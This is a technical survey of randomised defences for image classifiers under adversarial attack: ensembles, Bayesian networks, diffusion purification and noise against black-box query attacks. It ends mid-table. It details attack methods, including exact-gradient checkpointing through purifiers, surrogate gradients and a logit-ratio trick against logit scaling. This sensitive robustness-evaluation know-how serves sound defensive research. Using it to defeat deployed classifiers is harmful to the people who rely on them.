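An ensemble reaches the lower bound only if no single perturbation of an input fools more than one of its networks. In BAT, the second network has $\eta_2=1$, so the ensemble's error rate is at least 50% or the main network's error rate, whichever is lower. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, so the 55% reported originally and the 61.1% reported later were both impossible.

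The upper bound means that a random choice is never worse than always using the worst member. Averaging the members' scores can be worse than that. Suppose two classifiers have scores $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, a positive score means class 1, and the points $(-1,\ 2)$ and $(-1,\ -2)$ both belong to class 1. Each classifier gets one point right, so a random choice is right half the time. The averaged score is $x_1$, which is wrong on both points. Averaging can also be safer than a random choice, as in the two-draw example at the beginning.

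Real ensembles gain much less than the lower bound allows. Under the random-order version of ARC, the four BARRE networks in the table had a robust accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 48.7% for a single adversarially trained network under ARC. The members' own error rates would permit about 86%, but adversarial examples transfer between networks too easily for $P$ to be large. Adversarially training the networks separately achieved most of the same improvement, at 51.4%. The clearer benefit is that picking one network saves computation. An MRBoost ensemble that averaged four networks reached about 52% but needed four times as much computation per query.

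### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend the two-network condition to any distribution over classifiers. For each input, they take the share of classifiers that an attacker could fool one at a time and subtract the largest share that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's choice. Then

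$$\text{error rate under attack}=\text{average error rate of the members}-\text{average gap}.$$

Picking a model at random beats always using the best one exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the models' average error rate and the lowest error rate among them. In one example, no linear classifier has an error rate under attack below 1/3, but picking between two linear classifiers with equal probability lowers it to 1/4.

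However, they also prove that for two-class problems some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the random one. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "class 1", and let a fixed rule answer "class 1" whenever $s(x)>t$. Suppose an attacker can lower $s$ to 0.3 on an input from class 1. The random classifier then errs 70% of the time. The fixed rule errs if its threshold $t$ is at least 0.3, which is true of 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same holds for inputs from class 0, so the random classifier's error rate is the average of the fixed rules' error rates, and at least one fixed rule does at least as well as that average.

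For a randomised ensemble, the fixed rule is a weighted vote. With two equally likely linear classifiers, the vote outputs "class 1" either when at least one of them does or only when both do. Neither rule is linear, which explains how random choice could beat every linear classifier in the example. If a family of classifiers contains all such combinations, choosing at random within it gains nothing. But a vote has to run every member, while random choice runs only one, so the random ensemble may still suit someone with little computing power.

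The result doesn't extend to problems with more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) constructs data distributions on which a random classifier has a significantly lower error rate than any fixed one. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs belong to three different classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each common point a single label, so it can protect only one input, and its error rate is 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two candidate labels at each common point with equal probability. Each input is then safe half the time, and the error rate is 1/2.

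### What carries over to Bayesian networks

A BNN that answers from a single weight draw is a randomised ensemble with infinitely many members, so the matching penny gap formula applies to it directly. The members' average error rate is one minus the probabilistic robustness that Wicker and colleagues measure, averaged over inputs. The gap is what the attacker loses by not knowing the draw in advance. It is probably small for mean-field networks, whose draws tend to resemble each other and share weaknesses.

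ARC can't go through every model in a continuous distribution. An attacker could run it on a fixed sample of models, but the resulting perturbation may not fool newly drawn ones. It is easier to minimise the true-class probability averaged over fresh draws, a form of EOT, but this can still produce a perturbation that fools none of the models.

Most BNNs average their predictions, which removes the flaw that Dbouk and Shanbhag found, because the attacker then targets the same averaged prediction that the BNN outputs. If a BNN averaged the two networks in the diagonal example, its probability for the true class would never fall below 0.52 within the limit. An attack on the averaged prediction would therefore be correct if it found no adversarial example, although a random choice between the same networks could be wrong half the time. That averaged gradients fail on randomised ensembles thus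 does not cast doubt on the attacks by Feng and colleagues, which used the loss of the averaged prediction.

The theorem about fixed classifiers gives some support to averaging, but only for two-class problems. It also applies to votes with a suitably chosen threshold, while a BNN averages probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the usual BNN prediction is at least as robust as a single draw.

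## How are defences attacked that clean the input with a random diffusion model?

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, removes it with a generative model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In 2022 this defence seemed to beat adversarial training. Researchers have since lowered its best-known robustness figure from 71% to a little over 40%, mainly by computing better gradients.

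### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and people mostly use it to generate pictures from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

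where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

Nie and colleagues proved that the noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, so more noise hides an attack better, but it also hides more of what the image shows. For CIFAR-10 they chose $t^*=0.1$ and 100 denoising steps. At this $t^*$, the noise relative to the image has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, more than five times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

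The whole system is a stochastic classifier $f(x,\Theta)$ with an unusually large $\Theta$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the system draws that many random numbers at the start and again at each of the 100 steps, about 310,000 in all. The computation is also unusually long, because a large network must run 100 times in sequence before the classifier runs once.

### Memory and variance

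An attacker can run out of memory because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives an example in which five steps of a 2 GB model take up to 25 GB. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB, even with CIFAR-10's small images.

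The purifier's noise is a separate problem because it affects the output much more than small changes to the input do. An exact gradient for one run may therefore be of little use against the next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* compares the directions in which a purifier moves images. The average correlation between directions was 0.93 for slightly different copies of an image purified with the same noise, but only 0.22 for the same image purified with different noise.

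EOT reduces the variance but not the memory use, because each run is as long as before. An attacker therefore also needs a way to reduce memory use.

### Approximate gradients

Early evaluations avoided the memory problem by using BPDA with the identity as the substitute. Lee and Kim compared this with PGD using gradients taken through the purifier. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and 20 samples per step. BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200.

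| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP without guidance | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| GDMP, guided by squared error | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| GDMP, guided by structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

GDMP is a related defence that purifies the image several times and can guide the result towards the input. Guidance seemed harmless under BPDA but greatly reduced robustness under the better attack, probably because staying close to the input also keeps more of the adversarial perturbation.

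BPDA works badly here because the purifier is far from the identity function. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purification increased the average Euclidean distance between an attacked image and the clean original from about 1.1 to 3.6. It also shrank changes in most directions but preserved them in others. BPDA assumes a slope of 1 in every direction, so the attacker wastes much of the perturbation limit on changes that the purifier erases.

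For a stronger test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores no intermediate results. It starts from the cleaned image and solves the denoising equation backwards, reconstructing each earlier image and updating the gradient at each step. With steps of finite size, the reconstruction isn't exact, so the attacker computes the gradient at the wrong image. In an exaggerated example, each denoising step subtracts a tenth of a value, leaving 0.9 of it. The backward step then adds a tenth of what is left, which gives 0.99 of the original. After 100 steps in each direction, only 37% of the original value is recovered.

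With this method and 20 samples per step, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best network of the same architecture that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24%.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. The attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which leaves a computation short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The defence still takes all its 100 steps when it classifies the image. These results are for PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

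| Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.8% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.1% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.9% |

Even four coarse steps gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method did with 100. Lee and Kim could also backpropagate through the exact defence for a variant with ten denoising steps that add no fresh noise. Its robust accuracy was 36.0% against attacks using those gradients and 70.5% against attacks using the adjoint method. Both attacks differentiated the same ten steps, so the gap must come from errors in the adjoint method. Those errors probably depend on the solver's settings, because Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to reduce a similar variant's robust accuracy to 39.9%.

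The better gradients also reversed Nie and colleagues' result that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. In Lee and Kim's tests, one such classifier had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, 58.2% with a purifier at $t^*=0.1$ and 53.0% with one at $t^*=0.2$.

Lee and Kim also proposed a defence that purifies the image eight times with increasing noise. Its accuracy under attack was 55.8% with the most effective of six surrogates and 62.7% with the least effective. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that this defence had been tested only against the attack that broke DiffPure, and that nobody had designed a new attack for it.

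Surrogates remain common in newer evaluations. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses them in every experiment, citing Lee and Kim's finding that they are the greater threat. But Lee and Kim were comparing them with the adjoint method, and recommended backpropagating through the full defence whenever there is enough memory.

### Exact gradients from stored images

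Gradient checkpointing makes the full computation fit into memory by doing part of it twice. *ADBM* (2024) combined it with PGD and many samples, and measured 45.8% for DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used it and found DiffPure and GDMP weaker than originally claimed. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, describe the procedure in detail:

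1. Run the purifier forwards. After each denoising step, save the image and the noise, but discard the network's internal results.
2. Classify the cleaned image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the saved image and noise for the last denoising step, and recompute that one step with its internal results.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step's derivative, then discard the internal results again.
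5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step until the gradient reaches the original input.

If $D$ is one denoising step and $z_t$ its noise, each pass through step 4 applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Memory holds only one denoising step's internal results at a time. The saved images still accumulate, but 100 CIFAR-10 images and their noise take only about 2.5 MB. Du and colleagues checked that the results matched those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

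Running every denoising step twice makes the attack take longer. An attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, compared with 4 minutes for the surrogate and 23 for the adjoint method. MEFA averages over 20 purification runs at each attack step to handle the variance.

An exact gradient can still be uninformative. Du and colleagues also attacked the defence from *Stochastic Security*, which cleans an image using an energy-based model (EBM). This model gives realistic images a low energy $U$, and the purifier takes 1,500 noisy steps downhill:

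$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k .$$

The derivative of one step is $I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x_k)$. The original model used leaky ReLU activations, which make $U$ piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of each step is then the identity, and the exact gradient equals BPDA's. Du and colleagues therefore retrained the model with a smooth activation function.

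A coding error can have the same effect on a smooth model. *TARO* (2026) warns that attack software may treat the gradient inside a purifier as a constant, which drops the second-derivative term. Averaging over more noise draws doesn't restore that term.

### Lucky runs

As with other random networks, an evaluation that stops at the first error may count a rare error as a successful attack. If the system labels an attacked image correctly in 95% of runs, an evaluator who tests one new run after each of 100 attack steps has a 99.4% chance of seeing an error. Counting that error as a success is wrong if the deployed system averages many runs. Testing a single purification can also make a successful attack look like a failure. If an image gets the wrong label in 60% of runs, one test has a 40% chance of returning the right label, while a majority vote over 50 runs would be right only about 6%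 of the time.

MEFA runs this test separately from the attack. It saves the final attacked images, purifies each one 50 times and classifies it by the average logits. For the EBM, this takes 27 seconds per image, while repeating the whole attack takes 13 minutes.

Du and colleagues ran their attack on DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

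The test also changed the results of older attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes gradients one segment at a time and adds a loss on the purifier's intermediate images. It reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran its code and tested the saved images, they measured 55.5% with one purification and 61.6% with 50. They attribute such gaps to evaluations that keep the first image that causes an error.

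With adjoint gradients, the same test gave 91.7% on 100 images, compared with 70.6% in the original paper. The two evaluations used different images and attacks, but the original may have used poor gradients and counted some lucky runs as successes, two errors that would partly cancel.

### What exact gradients found

Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with 100 steps and 20 samples per step. "Runs" in the table means purifications per image in the final test. The DDPM purifier is a similar defence that uses a diffusion model with discrete time steps.

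| Defence | Limit | Clean, 50 runs | BPDA, 50 runs | Exact gradients, 1 run | Exact gradients, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.3% | 86.1% | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| DDPM purifier | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| DDPM purifier | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 89.8% | 85.1% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Smooth EBM | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
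| Smooth EBM | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.5% | 73.1% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

The retrained EBM lost almost all its apparent robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The original is probably no safer, since BPDA gave similar figures for both.

For both diffusion purifiers, averaging 50 runs helped the defender under the $\ell_2$ limit and the attacker under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Averaging makes the classifier give an image its usual label more consistently, whether that label is right or wrong.

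DiffPure's robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ limit has held up fairly well. Nie and colleagues reported 78.6%, Lee and Kim measured 79.5% with PGD, and the latest figure, with averaging, is 77.7%. The $\ell_\infty$ limit is a much harder test because it allows changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

The next table compares the main $\ell_\infty$ results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All use a limit of 8/255, the same classifier architecture (WideResNet-28-10), 20 samples per step and 510 or 512 images.

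| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 steps | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 steps | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 1 run | Exact | PGD, 100 steps | 43.5% |

Lee and Kim's two PGD results are the only ones that differ just in the gradient, and the surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points in that comparison. Exact gradients lowered it by another 3.3 points, which is about the uncertainty from testing on different sets of some 500 images. Most of the fall had therefore happened by 2023, and later work mainly confirms it.

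Du and colleagues report a larger advantage, because the surrogate left 50.4% accuracy when they ran it on their own 510 images. But clean accuracy with one run was also lower in that test, at 80% instead of 89%, so the two attacks were probably not tested against quite the same defence.

Exact gradients may matter more on ImageNet. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier, the originally reported robust accuracy was 40.9% under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% using 20 PGD steps, and Du and colleagues measured 24% using 50 steps and exact gradients, or 22% with 50 runs. All three attacks used 20 samples per step. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images and used more steps than Lee and Kim, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed entirely to exact gradients.

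### Holding the randomness fixed

Even exact gradients leave the attacker guessing which noise the defence will draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, first posted in 2025, removes that uncertainty by using the same random seeds for the attack and the final test. The table gives robust accuracies for $\ell_\infty$ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and attack | New noise, no averaging | New noise, averaged gradients | Same noise in attack and test |
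|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

About a third of the 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained. In an independent test cited in the study, accuracy with fixed randomness was even lower, at 16.8%. The ImageNet result relies on BPDA, so a better attack would probably lower it.

The study overstates its case when it attributes the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking by the noise. A real attacker may not know the noise in advance, so some of the difference may be genuine protection. Some of it also comes from a weak attack. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of a similar DDPM purifier to 44.8% without knowing the noise, using 200 steps and 20 samples per step. If the two purifiers are comparable, a stronger attack removes about 15 of the 36 points between 59.3% and 23.7%. The other 21 could be real protection, further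 weakness in the attack, or both.

The study also cites, as evidence that averaging fails, a correlation of only 0.17 between the averaged attack and the best attack on a particular noise draw. But even a perfect attack on the average would be expected to have a low correlation, because each draw's gradient is mostly noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all purifications can pull the attack in conflicting directions. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool, which should help for the same reason that ARC beats averaged gradients on randomised ensembles.

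The robustness that remains with fixed noise seems to come from compression. With the noise held fixed, the DDPM purifier shrank random changes to the input to 23% of their original length on average. To the classifier, a limit of 8/255 is then more like 1.8/255. The study predicts robust accuracy from this by measuring how large a change is needed to fool the classifier without the purifier, then counting the images that can withstand the compressed limit:

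| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Remaining length of a random change | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 23.1% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 19.5% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM (no fresh noise while denoising) | 28.1% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are too high in the first two rows, probably because an attacker can choose directions that the purifier compresses less than average.

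In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased the share of fresh noise in each denoising step, and concluded that randomness itself makes the defence stronger. The results above support this only in part. DDPM beats DDIM even when the attacker knows all the noise, so its advantage doesn't come only from hiding the gradient. But leaving out the initial noise, which makes the purifier less random, raised accuracy under the fixed-noise attack from 23.7% to 34.9%.

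## Does randomness help when the attacker sees only outputs or can keep trying?

The attacks on diffusion purifiers needed gradients from inside the system. An attacker who can only submit images and read the answers has to infer how to alter an image from how the answers change, and random noise makes this much harder. But the noise helps an attacker who needs only one wrong answer, because each submission is another chance to get one.

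### Finding a direction from output differences

Some query attacks read the scores that the system returns. Let $f(x)$ be the true class's lead over its strongest rival, which the attacker wants to push below zero. One family of attacks estimates the gradient by trying a random direction $u$ and computing

$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u ,$$

where $\mu$ is the length of the trial step. The attacker averages this over several directions and then moves the image as in PGD. The other family, random search, tries a change and keeps it if $f$ falls. The Square attack, a very efficient example, changes square patches of the image.

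Both methods rely on the difference between two outputs, which is small because the trial step is small. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that a little Gaussian noise on every input is therefore enough to disturb them. Suppose a trial step really lowers the lead by 0.01, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.071, seven times the real change. If the attacker submits each image $k$ times and averages, the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ and the number of queries rises by a factor of $k$:

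| Repeats of each image | Queries per comparison | Noise in the difference | Chance of seeing the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.071 | 56% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.022 | 67% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.007 | 92% |
| 136 | 272 | 0.006 | 95% |

With a budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker who wants 95% reliability can make only 36 such comparisons.

A longer trial step is often a better remedy. Making the step five times as long makes the real difference about five times as large, so the attacker needs only a twenty-fifth as many repeats. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, find that the defence depends on the ratio of the defender's noise $\nu$ to the attacker's step $\mu$. Their upper limit on the number of queries grows in proportion to $(\nu/\mu+0.71)^2$, so noise 20 times the step makes the limit about 860 times what it is without noise.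 But a longer step gives a less accurate estimate of the local slope. When they raised $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rates of two attacks rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

### What repeats achieved

Qin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every input and allowed each attack 10,000 queries per image, including repeats. The table gives the attacks' success rates. NES and ZO-signSGD estimate gradients.

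| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1 repeat | CIFAR-10: 5 | CIFAR-10: 10 | ImageNet: 1 repeat | ImageNet: 5 | ImageNet: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| NES | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 50.7% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 13.9% |

Repeating queries helped the Square attack a great deal, because each wrong comparison makes it keep a bad change or discard a good one. It did little for the attacks that estimate gradients, and made them weaker on ImageNet. Those attacks already average over many directions, and a query in a new direction reduces noise as much as a repeated query does and also adds information about the gradient.

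These figures overstate the defence's strength because NES and ZO-signSGD used a trial step of only 0.001, a twentieth the size of the noise. In a separate test on other networks, Qin and colleagues tuned the step and the number of repeats. NES then succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of ImageNet images against the same noise.

They also prove an upper limit on the attack's error that stays above zero even with unlimited repeats, and conclude that averaging has limited value. But with unlimited repeats, the attacker would learn the noisy network's exact average output, which is at least as smooth as the output of the network without noise. The error that remains in the limit is therefore a weakness of the proof and doesn't protect the network.

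### Random logit scaling

Noise on the input sometimes changes the predicted label, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids this by multiplying all the logits by a single random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The highest logit stays highest, so the label never changes, but the scores vary widely. For example, in a two-class network, a logit lead of 2 normally gives a probability of 88%, but the system returns 73% when $m=0.5$ and practically 100% when $m=10$.

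On CIFAR-10, the Square attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image when it could change each pixel by at most 0.05, using 115 queries on average. The next table shows its success against three defences when it queried each candidate image 1, 5 or 10 times, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Each attack could try 1,000 candidates, so it could make up to 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 queries.

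| Defence | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% (47) | 50.5% (1,287) | 55.5% (5,164) |
| Logit scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% (10) | 41.2% (101) | 42.5% (362) |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% (59) | 67.2% (815) | 74.2% (2,458) |

Logit scaling held up better than input noise, and the wider range of $m$ seemed best. But the low query counts in the second row suggest that the attack either succeeded almost at once or got stuck. The Square attack keeps a new candidate only if its score beats the best so far. One query with a very small $m$ can produce a score that later candidates almost never beat, even when they are better. In another test with one query per candidate, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the attack's success rate against the wider range only from 44.5% to 46.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues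 take such small increases as a sign of genuine robustness, but a stalled attack would also produce them.

Results with more repeats support the second explanation. With 25 repeats, the attack succeeded 75.7% of the time against the wide range, averaging 889 queries per success. Increasing to 100 repeats didn't help (73.2%), and against weak input noise it lowered success from 97.0% to 83.7%, probably because 10,000 queries then cover only 100 candidates.

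The attacker may not need to average, because every logit in an answer has the same multiplier. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1. The first leads the second by 2 and the third by 4, a ratio of 0.5. If the multiplier $m$ is 4, the logits become 20, 12 and 4, and the ratio is still $8/16=0.5$. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the lead. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, which would reveal the ratio in a single query. Their adaptive tests against logit scaling only averaged the outputs, so the measured robustness may be far too high.

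### A bias that averaging cannot remove

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that defenders should distort the scores in a fixed way instead of adding noise. If each answer contains a fixed error $b$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

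With $b=\sigma=0.05$, a hundred repeats reduce the typical error only from 0.071 to 0.050. The fixed error hinders the attacker only if it varies with the image, since a constant error would cancel when the attacker subtracts two answers.

Their defence computes the true gradient of the lead, then looks for altered class probabilities that would suggest a very different one. It limits how much the probabilities change in total and keeps the top label the same. This adds about 15% to the time per prediction. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries allowed per image. The average number of queries per success is in brackets. AAA is an earlier fixed defence that reshapes the scores so that they rise and fall like a wave.

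| Defence | Square | SignHunter | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% (112) | 99.0% (230) | 98.0% (186) |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 80.5% (179) | 66.5% (233) | 41.5% (186) |
| Logit scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% (91) | 21.1% (111) | 25.1% (24) |
| AAA | 43.4% (82) | 32.1% (177) | 38.1% (132) |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% (11) | 14.5% (72) | 28.1% (99) |

An attacker who knows the shape of a fixed distortion can allow for it. Dashtbani and colleagues broke AAA with the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. Pendulum raised the Square attack's success on a ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%.

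Javeri and colleagues tested their defence, gradient confusion, on an ImageNet vision transformer against two adaptive attacks. Pendulum succeeded 30.1% of the time, and averaging over 10 repeats succeeded 24.0% of the time. They compare the 30.1% with 36.2% for logit scaling and 40.5% for AAA. But the plain Square attack had succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion on the same network, so the defence's lead over logit scaling is only about 2 points. Averaging did worse than the plain attack because the defence gives the same answer every time, so nine in ten queries are wasted. Neither adaptive attack was specific to gradient confusion.

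The explanation is also incomplete. Over 100 steps of the Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true and the suggested gradient was 25 to 28 degrees. At 28 degrees, a small step along the suggested gradient makes 88% of the best possible progress, and a comparison in a random direction has the wrong sign only about 16% of the time. These errors seem too small to cut the attack's success from 99% to 31%. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause.

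*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping people from copying a model through its outputs, makes the same argument for a change that is fixed for each input. If a system does this by using the exact pixel values to choose its random numbers, resubmitting an image gives the same noise, but an attacker can still get fresh noise to average by slightly altering one pixel.

### Attacks that read only the label

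Logit scaling and gradient confusion keep the top label, so they don't hinder an attacker who ignores the scores. HopSkipJump is an attack of this kind. It starts from a very different image that the system already misclassifies and repeats three steps:

1. Search between this image and the original, halving the interval each time, until it finds the decision boundary.
2. Submit many small random changes around that point and use the labels to estimate which direction leads to the wrong class.
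3. Move in that direction, then search back towards the original.

One random answer in the first step can send the search for the decision boundary into the wrong half. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) relies on this effect. It adds noise to a network's internal activations so that the measured distance to the boundary varies.

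Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) confirmed in *PopSkipJump* that HopSkipJump is fragile when the classifier's answers are noisy. On MNIST, randomly changing 5% of the returned labels increased the median size of the attack's adversarial changes from 0.006 to 0.022 (Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of pixels). Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer reduced this to 0.007, but with 10% of the labels changed, the median under the same vote was 0.013.

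PopSkipJump estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and adjusts the number of queries. If each answer about whether the image keeps its label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the direction estimate needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many queries, which is 1.2 times for 5% errors, 4 times for 25% and 100 times for 45%. In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump's changes stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels.

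Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on networks with dropout, input noise, or random cropping and resizing. It found changes to the image that fooled them and were about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without randomness. These defences therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with enough queries, though at high noise levels attacking one image could take a million queries.

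### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues describe a persistent attacker who resubmits one image until the system errs, without estimating anything. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the defender fixes the random seed, there is still a 5% chance that the chosen seed gives a wrong answer, but the system then returns the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help.

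They measured the effect on randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They split the copies into groups, took each group's majority label as one prediction and calculated how often every prediction in a series would be right. As the number of tries grew, the random version became less robust than the fixed one at every group size, including the 100 copies used in the original defence.

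The comparison assumes that the attacker resubmits exactly the same image. An attacker who can change the image slightly between tries also gets new chances against a fixed system, although it will often give similar images the same answer.

### The case for fixed defences

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker by comparing random and fixed-seed versions of three defences under PGD. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the system used about five noisy copies per prediction. For a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, they were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested. This suggests the protection came from combining several copies or from the cleaning itself.

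DiffPure fits this conclusion less well. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two seeds and 67% with a single seed. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained with a single seed, but 21 points depended on randomness. Some of that difference may be real protection, and some may be due to a weaker attack. All three figures are far above the 42% that Du and colleagues later measured with exact gradients and 50 purifications per image, so this test is weak evidence of how robust DiffPure is with or without fresh noise.

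With fixed noise, randomised smoothing also loses its theoretical guarantee if the attacker knows the seed, because the guarantee assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise.

A practical advantage is that a fixed system is easier to test. One query settles whether a given image fools it, so an evaluator can search by brute force. The method that Lucas and colleagues propose, Subspace Grid-sweep, works as follows:

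1. Pick between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images.
2. Divide the permitted changes along these directions into a grid and test every point. With six directions and nine values for each, that is up to 531,441 images.
3. Test the same number of random points in the same small space.
4. Run PGD restricted to that space.
5. Compare the vulnerable images that each method found.

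If PGD misses images that the other searches find, the gradients are probably uninformative. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a fixed defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. These are the shares of all known vulnerable images that each method found:

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
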